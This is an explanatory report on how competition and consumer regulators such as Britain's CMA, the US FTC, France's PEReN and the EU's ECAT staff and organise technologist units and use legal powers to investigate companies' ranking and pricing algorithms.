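# How governments build the technical capacity to investigate algorithmic systems

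## What is an in-house technologist unit, and why did agencies set them up?

Competition and consumer agencies review mergers, pursue cartels, act against dominant firms that shut out rivals, and stop traders from misleading customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) each do all of this, while some other countries divide the work among several agencies. Lawyers and economists have long done most of this work. Since about 2018, many agencies have also hired data scientists, software engineers and other technical staff into permanent teams, largely because so much of the conduct they investigate now takes place inside software.

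Governments have since set up bodies to examine frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Like the agencies' in-house teams, these bodies have to question companies that know their own systems far better than outsiders do. The agencies' teams have worked on that problem for longer.

### A ranking that nobody on the team can read

Suppose an agency suspects that a shopping site, which sells other firms' goods alongside its own, pushes its own products up the search results. The agency's lawyers know what the law forbids, and its economists can estimate what a higher position is worth in sales. But software orders the results by weighing many signals at once, and nobody on the team can read that software. The company replies that its products rank high because customers like them. The team cannot tell whether that is true, and may not know which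 records would settle it.

South Korea's regulator is in a dispute of this kind with Coupang, the country's largest online retailer. In June 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined the company 140 billion won, about $102 million. It alleged that Coupang had manipulated its search algorithm to put its private labels and other goods it sold directly at the top, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. The fine later rose to 162.8 billion won because the regulator counted about 11 more months of sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang*. Coupang appealed, and at a hearing in June 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether a ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in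 latest appeal hearing*). Someone who can read the software can establish what the ranking does, but lawyers and courts still have to decide whether it is unfair.

The European Commission's case against Google Shopping illustrates what an investigation of an algorithmic system can find. Google ran algorithms designed to keep poor-quality sites out of its top results. As the CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) recounts, these pushed competing price-comparison services down the page, but Google exempted its own service from them. A visitor sees the order of the results but can't see the exemption, which is part of how Google built the system.

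An algorithmic system is software, together with its data and settings, that a company uses to rank, price, target, recommend or decide. The definition includes data and settings because, according to the CMA, some complex algorithms do harm only with a particular dataset or in a particular application. A technologist is someone an agency employs for skill in data, software, design or security, as distinct from its lawyers and economists. A technologist unit is a standing team of technologists inside a public agency that works on the agency's investigations. The term excludes the IT department, which runs the agency's own computers, and a professor whom the agency hires for a single trial.

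Agencies deal with algorithmic systems in both enforcement and supervision. In enforcement, they investigate suspected breaches of the law case by case. Supervision is the continuing oversight of named companies, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

There are also two ways to study a system. Outside testing uses only what any user or visitor can see. In 2018, the European Commission sent mystery shoppers to 160 e-commerce sites and found that 61% of the sites personalised the ranking of search results. This showed that the practice was common, but an outsider often cannot tell which facts about a shopper a site is using. Inside examination draws on the company's own data, code, documents, experiments or staff. In its case against Trivago, a hotel price-comparison site, Australia's competition agency brought in experts to analyse the code and the data going in and out. The agency established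 that the ranking gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago.

### Why complaints and confessions miss it

Agencies have usually learned of wrongdoing through complaints from customers and rivals, or from cartel members using leniency programmes, which promise lighter treatment to firms that confess. Stefan Hunt, who founded the CMA's unit and still headed it at the time, wrote in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022) that complaints and leniency had largely determined which cases agencies took, so their work was mostly reactive.

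Both channels depend on someone knowing that something is wrong. The CMA's *Algorithms, where's the harm* (2021) uses the example of a hotel booking site, where customers see a list that appears to put the best rates first. In 2019 the CMA found that some sites were ranking hotels partly by the commission each hotel paid, without telling customers. Someone who books from such a list gets a room at the price shown, and nothing on the page would prompt a complaint, even though there may have been a better room further down. Personalisation makes the problem worse because each customer sees only one version of the page and has no other to compare it with.

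Rival businesses notice more than customers do. Publishers told the CMA about sudden, unexplained changes to the ranking algorithms of Google Search and Facebook's News Feed, and specialised search firms complained that Google favoured its own services. These complaints were useful because they gave the agency grounds for suspicion. But a business that loses traffic can't easily tell whether the platform meant to demote a rival or simply improved its results, so the agency still has to find the cause.

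Leniency covers fewer cases. It works on conspiracies, where each member has reason to fear that another will confess first, but not on a company acting alone to manipulate its own ranking. If two sellers agree to fix prices and use software to enforce the deal, there is still an agreement to confess. If pricing programs learn by themselves to stop undercutting one another, there may not be one. Simulations show that this can happen, but evidence from real markets is scarce. In 2021 the CMA knew of only one such study, on German petrol stations. It estimated that stations' margins rose by about 9% after they adopted algorithmic pricing, but only where they had local competitors. It also estimated that the rise, which drivers would have had no way of seeing, began roughly a year after the market had adopted the software.

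Hunt thought technologists could make agencies less dependent on tips. Sectoral regulators, such as financial regulators, already receive regular data from the firms they oversee and check it for problems. A competition agency can partly do the same by scraping, which means collecting information from websites automatically. The CMA had ordered payday lenders to link to a price-comparison site, so its unit wrote code to check the lenders' websites for the link, and the agency wrote to the firms that lacked one. Hunt conceded that it was unclear whether such broad monitoring would be worth the cost.

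### The information gap

The main reason agencies gave for hiring technologists was that companies knew much that the agencies did not. Hunt attributes the growing "information asymmetry between firms and agencies" to massive data sets, complex machine learning, and constant testing of designs on users. According to the paper, Google ran more than 464,000 experiments on its search service in 2019, or over 1,200 a day. Each could show the company how people respond to a change in what they see. An agency without access to the results has to learn this from the academic literature or its own experiments.

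Hunt judged that a regulator's methods need not lag far behind those of large technology firms, because former colleagues from financial regulation had gone to work for such firms. Knowledge of a particular firm's systems was harder to match, since it accumulates inside the firm. A good data scientist can bring the necessary methods to a unit on the first day, but to learn how Amazon's review filters work, for example, they need Amazon's documents and data and time to study them.

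Other officials made the same argument. UKTN's *The UK's competition watchdog wants to keep up with AI* (2017) quoted Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, as saying that some companies "have a lot of internal knowledge that we don't necessarily have". The agency said it aimed to match "the increasing levels of expertise in companies", in a statement printed in The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017). In France, the *Rapport d'activité 2021* of PEReN, the state's pool of data scientists for regulating platforms, referred to correcting the public authorities' technical deficit against the large platforms.

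All of these people were either asking for technologists or defending the ones they had, and none of them measured the gap. Hunt's paper is the fullest account by an insider, and it carries a notice that the views are Hunt's own and not the CMA's. Evidence was also limited for some of the harms the new teams were meant to look for. The CMA's review, for example, found only limited evidence that online retailers advertise different prices to different people, and little research on real-world effects more generally. The agencies could fairly answer that evidence of hidden practices is hard to find without the skill to look for it, but this means the original case for the units rested partly on a bet that the harms were real.

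Hunt also conceded that an economist or a lawyer could "absolutely" understand the technology in these cases. But a technologist gets to the important details sooner and is more likely to notice when a company's answer is misleading. Hunt reports that in some meetings, members of the unit enabled the CMA to determine on the spot that a company's account was technically misleading. The paper does not name the companies, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

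### What the units do

Hunt assigns a technologist unit five roles. The examples here all come from the CMA.

1. Expert advice on data and technology. Three technologists worked within the antitrust team examining Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser.
2. Data acquisition and analysis. The unit matched a week of British searches on Google and Bing and found that Bing saw fewer than 1 in 100 of Google's rarer queries, while Google saw over 30% of Bing's.
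3. Tool building. A portal that checks and processes companies' documents cut the wait before merger staff could read them from four days to one.
4. Behavioural science. Specialists studied how the emails, websites and notifications of antivirus firms affected customers whose contracts renewed automatically.
5. Research and horizon scanning, which means watching for new technologies before they cause trouble. The unit's behavioural team published a list of 21 worrying practices in the design of online choices.

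The shopping-site case would involve most of these. An adviser would help the lawyers draft the demand for information so that it covered the signals the ranking uses and any exemptions from them, in words the company's engineers could not easily misread. Data scientists would compare how the site's own products and its rivals' products ranked when price, delivery and customer ratings were similar. Behavioural scientists would study how much position matters, since people tend to pick options near the top of a list whatever their merits. If the company handed over a few million documents, the tools would make them searchable. The team would already know from earlier research what kind of favouritism to look for.

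Hunt had no doubt that advice was the role with the best return per person, because one or two people could speed up a whole team or change the direction of a case. Scraping and large-scale data analysis also mattered but needed more staff. Tools took longer to produce benefits, partly because busy case teams had to spend time helping to shape them. This ranking is Hunt's judgment, which the paper supports with examples but not with a comparison of costs and results.

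### Who founded what, and when

The FTC began with one person, Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who started full time as its first chief technologist in January 2011. The FTC described his job as advising the agency on evolving technology and policy. Similarly, the Dutch authority hired its first data scientist in 2016, and its data scientists worked in different parts of the agency for years before it began to gather them into a unit.

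The CMA announced a dedicated team in November 2017. It later appointed Hunt to lead the team and help the agency understand how, in the CMA's words, "data, machine learning and other algorithms" affect markets and people. The unit launched in February 2019. The French competition authority followed with a digital economy unit in January 2020, Australia's agency reorganised around a data and intelligence branch in early 2021, and the European Commission's competition department announced its own team that October. Bill Kovacic, a former FTC chair who had also sat on the CMA's board, ranked this shift among the five most important developments in competition policy in thirty years, alongside leniency.

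France had meanwhile tried a different arrangement, creating PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique) by a decree of 31 August 2020. According to the French Ministry of Culture, PEReN pools digital expertise and lends it to ministries and independent authorities that oversee platforms. It fits the definition of a technologist unit somewhat loosely, because it belongs to no single regulator and usually supports investigations run by other bodies.

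In 2023 the FTC created its Office of Technology, a central team under the chief technologist. It already had technologists in several divisions, as did other American agencies. Cuts after January 2025 affected some of these teams. The FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* compared the new office with the agency's response to radio in the 1930s, when staff collected advertising copy and product samples and asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service for scientific opinions. Asking outside experts had worked for products like heating pads advertised as a cure for rheumatism, but the FTC argued that by 2023 too many of its cases involved technology to keep finding experts one case at a time.

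The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened within the European Commission in April 2023. According to the Commission's *About ECAT*, it exists to give scientific and technical support for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. ERA Portal Austria's *Presentation European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, a notice for the launch event, linked the centre to the Commission's "new tasks as regulator". Under the Act, the Commission continuously oversees the largest platforms. The CMA and FTC teams had developed around individual cases, whereas ECAT's job included supervision from the start.

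## How are the units staffed and organised?

Technologist units are small. The CMA's unit, one of the largest, had almost 50 people in June 2022, while the French competition authority's started with five. Governments have organised these units in three ways: as a team inside one agency, as a service that several regulators share, and as a research centre attached to an enforcer. The choice affects who decides what the technologists work on and how much of a case they can see.

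### A unit inside the agency

Before 2019, economists usually led the CMA's work on data and technology. When Hunt founded the new unit, it joined the economics group, and its head reported to the chief economist. This meant the agency didn't have to set up a separate directorate. It also helped the newcomers get to know the agency, because the economists already worked closely with case teams and knew which new cases might need a data scientist.

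Hunt's unit then had to decide how deeply to involve its people in each case. An embedded technologist attends most case meetings, including those with the companies, and comes to understand the whole case. That takes a lot of time, so the unit usually advised from a distance and embedded people only in cases that stood to gain a great deal. In June 2022 about 25 of its members worked on cases, compared with about 100 economists. These members took part in almost all of the CMA's digital cases, but spent more than a small amount of time on only two or three.

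Hunt acknowledged that staff stretched this thin and new to competition work had limited influence on how a case team designed its analysis at the start. If lawyers and economists have already chosen the question and demanded the data, a technologist who joins later can improve the answer but may be too late to ask for different data.

Other agencies have placed technologists closer to the cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees consumer finance in the United States. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer* describes technologists who worked on the bureau's examinations and investigations of firms, where they assessed lenders' algorithms and looked for misleading designs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has technical staff in different parts of the organisation.

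Stephanie Nguyen, who led the FTC's Office of Technology, explained in Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that the agency needed a central team to develop and spread good practice because technology cuts across industries. Dispersed technologists know their own cases well but may solve the same problem without knowing that colleagues already have.

The CMA has since moved its technologists into a Data, Technology and Insight directorate, according to its November 2025 job advertisement *Lead Data Scientist*. The directorate also provides everyone at the CMA with the tools for their jobs and leads the agency's digital transformation, including its use of AI. Hunt's unit built and ran its own tools but was not responsible for general IT. Putting data scientists in the same directorate as general IT could make it easier for them to get the software they need, which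 Hunt considered essential, but it could also draw them away from investigations and into internal projects.

### A service that several regulators share

France's PEReN answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. It signs an agreement with each ministry or regulator it supports. The agreement takes account of that body's legal powers, such as whether it may collect data or call on outside staff.

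The case for sharing is largely about cost. New EU laws were going to require French regulators to audit algorithms and assess the risks that large platforms pose to society. *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique* (2023), by de Mercey and Ravier, two senior state engineers who reviewed the system for the economy ministry, argued that France could not afford to give each regulator a team large enough to work effectively on its own. PEReN had about twenty experts at the time, who could support bodies including four independent authorities, with nearly 1,000 staff between them, and a consumer protection directorate with about 2,900. Sharing also lets PEReN build a tool for one regulator and then offer it to the others.

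The review praised PEReN's work but found problems with the arrangement. Interviews suggested that regulators might face obstacles in passing on information they had gathered during an inspection. A shared expert who can't see the case file can still build tools and explain how a type of system works, but can't help much with the evidence. PEReN drew up a yearly programme of work and made room for urgent matters, but no rule guaranteed that it would accept a regulator's request, even in the middle of an investigation. De Mercey and Ravier recommended giving priority to regulators' requests on the most important subjects, including the Digital Services Act.

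They also warned that regulators would not trust PEReN if it came to look like a potential rival, so it should only provide expertise. Yet they wanted it to hire economists and perhaps lawyers, because some questions, such as the risks that a large platform creates, need technical, economic and legal knowledge. The two recommendations conflict somewhat, since a service with its own lawyers and economists would look more like a regulator.

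PEReN's funding makes its position less secure. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*, PEReN had no dedicated budget line, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate paid for its staff and running costs. That directorate also makes industrial policy and negotiates French positions on EU digital laws. Independent regulators therefore borrow their experts from a service that a ministry could shrink, although this does not show that the ministry influences PEReN's findings. PEReN asked for resources of its own.

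Investigations are also only part of PEReN's work, so a regulator that wants help with a case has to compete with other projects. PEReN launched 70 projects in 2023. Its staff have, for example, helped the government write a decree on parental controls, advised French negotiators on EU proposals, and built a prototype browser filter that blocks scam sites.

Regulators that share expertise still need technologists of their own. De Mercey and Ravier accepted that every authority must have enough skill to understand the issues and discuss them with companies. The French competition authority has kept its own digital unit, and the data protection authority has a laboratory that builds and tests prototypes.

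### A research centre attached to an enforcer

ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Another Commission department, DG Connect, enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and can send ECAT requests. According to its website (*European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, 2026), ECAT provides technical help with enforcement and researches the long-term effects of platforms' algorithms. Its staff work in Seville, Brussels and Ispra, Italy.

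Regulators often lack an established way to test these systems, which is one reason to involve researchers. In FedScoop's *Europe's fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*, published in late 2024, an ECAT researcher said the biggest challenge was finding practical approaches to algorithms that had no standard method of evaluation. Developing a method can take longer than a case team has, but a research centre can take the time and reuse the method in later cases.

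Researchers may produce work that investigators cannot use. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms, told FedScoop that ECAT seemed to employ mainly former academics. She thought its papers were useful but were mostly literature reviews and traditional academic work, and did not draw on its privileged access to platforms, possibly for legal reasons. She saw value in having the researchers in the same building as people who support investigations. Her criticism covers only the work outsiders can see, because ECAT keeps its contributions to investigations largely confidential.

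More recent evidence suggests that some of the staff help investigate cases. In March 2026 the Joint Research Centre advertised for an applied data scientist to join the ECAT team that works on enforcement. The person might run experiments on platforms, request information about their algorithms, and produce evidence for formal infringement cases. However, a job description can't show how much of this work is used in cases.

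DG Connect has also hired its own technical staff. The Commission recruited 80 people for its work under the Act in 2025, and 54 of them joined DG Connect, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The recruits included data scientists, technology specialists, lawyers and policy officers, though the report has no breakdown by profession. Like the French regulators, the Commission uses both its own specialists and outside ones.

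### How many people work in them

Most of the published figures are several years old, and they cover different kinds of staff. For example, Innovation Origins reported a planned team of 30 experts for ECAT, while Technology Times reported 30 to 40 people.

| Body | What the figure covers | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA (Britain) | Data scientists | 15 | May 2019 | CMA |
| CMA | Data scientists and engineers | 20 | October 2019 | CMA |
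| CMA | Whole unit, including digital forensics | Almost 50 | June 2022 | Hunt |
| CMA | Data scientists and engineers in one team | About 20 | November 2025 | CMA |
| FTC (US) | Planned hires, roughly doubling the number of technologists | About 12 | 2023 | Popular Science |
| CFPB (US) | Technologists | No figure given | – | Chopra and Meyer |
| PEReN (France) | Experts | About 20 | March 2023 | De Mercey and Ravier |
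| French competition authority | Digital economy unit | 5 | January 2020 | Hunt |
| ECAT (EU) | Planned staff | 30 to 40 | 2023 | Technology Times |
| ECAT | Full-time staff | 35 | Late 2024 | FedScoop |
| European Commission | All staff on fee-funded work under the Digital Services Act, in full-time equivalents | About 138 | 2025 | European Commission |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Strategic Data Analysis Unit | 19 | June 2022 | Hunt |
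| Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets | Data scientists | About 20 | June 2022 | Hunt |
| Canadian Competition Bureau | Digital Enforcement and Intelligence Branch | No figure given | June 2022 | Hunt |

The CMA's count of its team more than doubled in under three years, to almost 50, but some of that growth came from moving existing staff. The count includes specialists in digital forensics, who recover evidence from devices, and in eDiscovery, who collect and sort electronic documents. The CMA had people with these skills before it had the unit. The number of data scientists and engineers was about the same in November 2025 as in October 2019, if the two counts cover the same kinds of job. If they do, most of the lasting growth must have been in other skills.

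There is no current total for the CMA's technologists. MLex reported that staffing in the CMA's Digital Markets Unit had fallen by 16% since the start of 2025, but that is a separate team, set up to regulate the largest technology companies. The latest available numbers for Australia and the Netherlands date from 2022. PEReN's 2023 report shows that its staff grew, but it charts the growth as an index, with 2021 set at 100, and doesn't give the number of staff. The Commission reported that it paid €1 million for ECAT's help in 2025, but not how many people ECAT employed. The American figures predate the cuts that began in January 2025.

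Without current staff numbers, outsiders cannot easily judge whether agencies have kept up their investment. Agencies tend to announce how many people they have hired when a unit opens and is growing, but they have less reason to publicise a unit that has stopped growing.

### The four skills, and the one the CMA left out

Hunt sorts the CMA's technologists into four groups, including data scientists, data engineers and behavioural scientists. Data scientists use statistics and machine learning to extract information from data. They resemble econometricians, the economists who specialise in statistics, but use a wider range of practical methods. Data engineers build the systems that collect, store and process the data, and keep them secure. Behavioural scientists study how people make decisions, drawing on psychology, economics and sometimes anthropology.

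The fourth group, technology insight, does mainly qualitative work. Its members find out how a company's technology works and explain to lawyers and economists what this means for the case. As the CMA described the job in April 2023, an adviser might read the technical specification of a company's system or question the engineers who built it. If a company cites security or privacy as a reason for refusing to share data with rivals, the adviser has to work out what the trade-off is.

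The unit had no such group at first. It had hired data scientists and engineers, and assumed they would want to join cases of obvious public importance, such as those on the power of Google and Facebook in digital advertising. Hunt soon found that most of them preferred to work with data and code. Much of the work on a competition case is learning about particular firms and markets, and a data scientist who spends a year doing this gets little practice in the skills their career depends on. One exception was a data engineer who already knew something about online tracking. She became a core member of the team studying digital advertising, proposed a new line of investigation and wrote the part of the final report on tracking. But the CMA could not count on finding a volunteer like her for every case.

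In October 2019, eight months after the unit's launch, the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (2019) advertised the agency's first technology insight jobs. It asked for strong communicators who knew about new technology and wanted to learn more. Some of the people who joined had been data scientists or engineers. Others came from law, economics or technology policy, and a few already worked elsewhere in the CMA. They became the unit's usual first contact with a case team, and brought in data scientists or engineers when there was something to analyse. This group in particular gave the advice that Hunt considered the unit's best use of staff.

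The same announcement advertised for project managers. A data scientist had told Hunt that data scientists were bad at managing projects and disliked it, so the unit gave the task to specialists, as technology companies do. The unit also grouped its staff by skill and formed mixed teams for particular projects, rather than setting up permanent mixed teams for tasks such as designing remedies. Grouping by skill lets data scientists learn from one another, but a case team may then have to deal with several groups.

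Other agencies have wanted a different mix. In 2023 the FTC's Nguyen was looking for security engineers, software engineers, data scientists, designers, and experts on advertising technology and virtual reality. Security engineers would be useful to an agency that brings many cases about companies' handling of personal data. Security engineers are not one of the CMA's four groups, although its data engineers and technology insight staff deal with some security questions.

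### Was hiring easier than expected?

Hunt reported that hiring talented staff had been "somewhat easier than we expected", even though companies can usually pay technologists more than agencies can. In Hunt's account, the main attraction was the mission of protecting consumers, especially for people early in their careers. The work is interesting too, because agencies can demand data that no other organisation can get. The unit also advertised many posts at once, so more of the people who saw the campaign found a job that suited them.

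Hunt founded the unit and wrote partly to encourage other agencies to set up their own. The claim is also relative to expectations, which may have been low. The CMA's May 2019 announcement that it had recruited 15 data scientists in six months supports the claim, but Hunt also wrote the announcement.

Technology Times reported that the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which planned to employ at most 40 people, received more than 500 applications in response to its first job advertisements. That shows plenty of interest in this kind of work, but not how many applicants were qualified or how many turned down an offer.

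Other evidence, however, suggests that governments struggle to recruit technical staff. FedScoop reported that ECAT often found it difficult to hire people who could earn much more in the private sector. Helming said that salaries at ECAT and the Commission's AI Office did not attract people from technology companies. A White House task force on AI hiring acknowledged in April 2024 that the US government could not compete on salary, and suggested incentive pay and remote work instead. PEReN described competition for its kind of staff as particularly intense, and hoped that new government pay rules from January 2024 would help. The Commission's recruits for the Digital Services Act arrived later than planned in 2025, but they were recruited for every type of job, and the Commission gave no reason for the delay.

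These accounts are easier to reconcile if the difficulty of hiring depends on seniority. Hunt found it hard to hire people with strong technical knowledge who also wanted to do qualitative work and could quickly learn competition law and economics. The CMA's early recruits included many recent postgraduates, as well as people with commercial experience, and ECAT seems to have drawn on universities. A public mission and unusual data may well be enough to attract people early in their careers. The evidence that these also attract experienced engineers from large technology companies is much weaker. None of the accounts includes the figures that would settle this, such as how long posts stay empty, how many candidates decline an offer and how soon recruits leave.

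### Pay, tests and conflicts of interest

In November 2025 the CMA advertised for a lead data scientist, who would run whole projects, at £61,575 a year. People new to the civil service start at the bottom of the pay band except in exceptional circumstances, so a candidate with a better offer from industry has little room to negotiate. The CMA's advertisement *Lead Data Engineer*, which closed in March 2026, offered £63,800 to £71,550 for someone who would also manage other engineers. *Data Engineer*, for a less senior post at the CMA, offered £49,400 to £53,200. The CMA also pays about £18,000 a year into the pension of someone at the lead grade, which narrows the gap with industry for anyone who plans to stay.

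The ECAT post advertised in March 2026 paid between €4,449 and €6,444 a month. Applicants needed a doctorate, or a degree and at least three years' experience. The successful candidate would be a contract agent rather than a permanent EU official. Contract agents did about two-thirds of the Commission's fee-funded work under the Digital Services Act in 2025. ECAT also takes civil servants on temporary loan from national governments, according to its *Vacancies for Seconded National Experts*. They bring experience from national regulators, but take what they have learned with them when they go home.

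The CMA relies on tests to choose among applicants. Hunt favoured coding tests wherever possible, because research on recruitment suggested that tasks taken from the job are the best guide to later performance. Candidates for the 2025 post still had to pass a test in coding and data science before the agency would interview them. A coding test is less useful for technology insight, where an adviser has to question a company's engineers and explain the answers to a lawyer.

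Conflicts of interest are another concern, since technologists move between government and industry. An engineer may own shares in a company under investigation or hope to work there next. The CMA's 2026 advertisement mentions a criminal-record check and the Civil Service Code, the general rules of conduct for British officials, but contains nothing specific about shareholdings or later jobs. Applicants from technology companies therefore could not tell from it what they would have to give up.

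### Keeping technologists, and finding people to lead them

Most of the CMA's technologists did not expect to spend their careers in competition policy. A competition lawyer who leaves may do related work at a law firm, but a data scientist can go to almost any industry. The unit therefore considered how interesting projects would be when choosing them, and tried to keep data scientists and engineers on technical tasks. It also built its own computing platform, because slow internal procedures for getting software would have made their work impossible. Choosing projects partly for their interest has a drawback for the agency, since the most interesting project for a data scientist is not always the one that a case needs most. Hunt hoped these measures would help with retention but gave no figures for staff turnover.

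Senior managers were the hardest to find because they need technical knowledge, an understanding of competition and consumer law, and the ability to lead people. When the CMA advertised for a director of algorithm assessment and technology insight, it received very many enquiries and applications, but Hunt still described the supply of people with this combination as thin. An agency can promote its own technologists if they stay long enough to learn the law. In 2022 the unit was trying to make "competition technologist" a recognised profession alongside competition lawyer and competition economist, with its own career path.

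## What can an agency compel a company to show it?

A technologist can learn something about a ranking from the website, but the company can keep its code, logs and past experiment results private unless the law makes it share them. Agencies therefore depend on compulsory power, the legal authority to require a company, under threat of penalty, to hand over information or submit to a test or inspection.

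These powers range roughly from less to more intrusive. The least intrusive is the power to demand documents and written answers. Beyond that, an agency can get data in bulk, question engineers, order a test, enter the company's offices or monitor a system for years. The more intrusive powers generally reveal more about how a system behaves.

The FTC gets its powers from the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 1914), since amended many times. The CMA got its strongest powers from the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which covers firms with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) lets the European Commission investigate platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The table gives the main provisions for each rung and the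 maximum penalty for refusing. Percentages refer to worldwide turnover, or total sales.

| Rung | FTC | CMA (digital markets) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and written answers | Sections 6(b), 9 and 20: a daily charge for late 6(b) reports; contempt of court for defying a court order | Section 69: 1%, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay | Article 67: 1%, plus 5% of daily turnover if the company defies a formal decision |
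| Bulk data | Sections 6(b) and 20: same penalties as for documents | Section 69: same penalties as for documents | Articles 67 and 72: 1%, with daily payments only under Article 67 |
| Explanations from engineers | Section 20, sworn testimony: contempt of court | Section 72: £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, for an individual | Article 68: none, because interviews are voluntary |
| A test run to order | No express power | Section 69(5): same penalties as for documents | No express power in Articles 67 to 69 or 72 |
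| On-site inspection | Section 9, documents only: contempt of court or prosecution | Sections 71, 74 and 75: 1%, plus 5% of daily turnover; up to two years in prison for obstructing a search | Article 69: 1%, plus 5% of daily turnover |
| Continuing access | Section 6(b), annual reports: a daily charge | Section 69, a duty to collect and keep data: same penalties as for documents | Article 72: 1%, with no daily payments |

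### Documents, answers and bulk data

When the FTC suspects a breach of the law, it can send a civil investigative demand for documents, physical objects, written reports, answers to questions or testimony. Section 6(b) also lets the agency put written questions to companies about their business and practices, and it can require answers under oath, even if it suspects none of them of a breach. That suits questions about a whole industry, such as how retailers use pricing software. A commissioner must personally sign every compulsory demand, so a technologist who spots a gap in the answers can't send another one on their own.

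Under Article 67, the Commission can seek information from a company by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring one. If it adopts a decision, it can also fine the company for not answering.

British law defines information more broadly, to include code, algorithms, drafts and instant messages, according to the CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*. The CMA can also make a firm generate information it does not already have, for example by combining its financial records in a new way or setting out how its code has changed over time. Without this power, a company could truthfully reply that the table an investigator wants does not exist. The FTC can partly do the same by demanding a written report.

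Agencies could get large datasets well before the 2024 Act. For its study of digital advertising, which began in 2019, the CMA obtained more than four terabytes of data from Google and Microsoft's Bing. It later requested about 500 gigabytes from Apple and Google on how people use their app stores. Hunt wrote that the agency could not have done the advertising analysis without advanced data-handling skills, which suggests that skilled staff were at least as scarce as legal authority. In the EU, *DSA Recital 96* mentions data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of systems that moderate content, recommend it or place advertisements.

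### Questioning the engineers

Documents often leave out why a team built a system a certain way or which parts of a specification it abandoned, but the engineers may remember. In Britain, the CMA can order anyone with relevant information to answer questions, on oath if necessary. Under its guidance, a lawyer who acts only for the company should generally not attend, because an employee may speak less openly in front of one. The FTC can also take sworn testimony. The witness may bring a lawyer but can refuse to answer a question only on the basis of a legal right or privilege.

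The Commission has more power to question a company's staff during an inspection of its offices than in an interview. Under Article 68, it can interview only people who agree to talk. During an inspection under Article 69, its officials can question any member of staff and require the company to explain its algorithms. If an employee gives a wrong answer and the company does not correct it in time, the company risks a fine.

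The CMA can also require a firm to name a senior manager who can make sure it answers properly. If the firm fails to answer and the manager had no reasonable excuse for allowing this, the CMA can fine the manager as well as the firm. The manager's fine is limited to £30,000, plus up to £15,000 a day, which is trivial for a large company but not for most people.

### A test run to order

Logs record what happened under the ranking the company chose, but they can't directly show what customers would have bought under a different one. A company can find out by showing a new ranking to some visitors and comparing their purchases with everyone else's, and section 69(5) lets the CMA order this kind of test. The CMA can require a firm to change its usual conduct towards some or all of its users, or to perform a specified demonstration. In the shopping-site case, the agency might have the site ignore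 profit margins when it ranks products for a random tenth of visitors, and report what those visitors buy.

Before it had this power, the CMA depended on companies having already run the right experiment. It was lucky in its advertising study, because Google had run a large trial of how publishers' revenue changes when advertisers lose access to tracking cookies.

When the CMA consulted on its guidance, Amazon called the powers to order tests and changes of conduct "unprecedented". That is fair as a matter of law, since neither the FTC Act nor Articles 67 to 69 and 72 of the Digital Services Act contain an express equivalent, although the EU's AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations of general-purpose AI models. A test also affects real customers, and a badly designed one could lose a company sales. But large platforms already experiment on their users constantly, and the difference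 for them is that a regulator may now choose what to test.

The CMA's guidance includes some safeguards for ordering a test. The agency will consider whether the test would provide important evidence, whether the firm has the equipment to run it reliably, and whether the cost is proportionate. It also expects to discuss a draft of the order with the firm first. Supervision is the weak point, because CMA staff can insist on watching a test, in person or remotely, only if the firm has already failed to comply with a demand for information or failed to help a CMA-appointed expert. Until then, the agency has to trust the firm to run the test as instructed, or detect any fault from the results.

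### Inspections and continuing access

CMA officers investigating a suspected breach can enter business premises without a warrant, usually with two working days' notice. They need no notice if they reasonably suspect that the firm under investigation occupies the building. With a warrant they can use reasonable force, search homes as well as offices, and demand passwords and encryption keys. Under the guidance, the CMA uses warrants mainly when it fears that someone will destroy the evidence.

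A company's office contains little of its algorithmic system, which may run on servers on another continent. The British Act therefore covers information that officers can access from the premises, wherever the company stores it. The Commission can bring outside experts to an inspection and require access to the company's IT systems. National police may help if the company resists. If a national judge has to authorise this help, the judge can check that force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary.

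Inspections capture a system at one moment, but companies change their systems all the time. Article 72 therefore lets the Commission monitor a platform continuously, even if it does not suspect a breach. It can order access to databases and algorithms, ask for explanations, and make the company keep documents. A company that refuses can be fined up to 1% of turnover, but it does not face the daily payments in Article 76, which cover only information decisions, inspections and some later orders. To impose daily payments, the Commission would have to demand the information again through a decision under Article 67.

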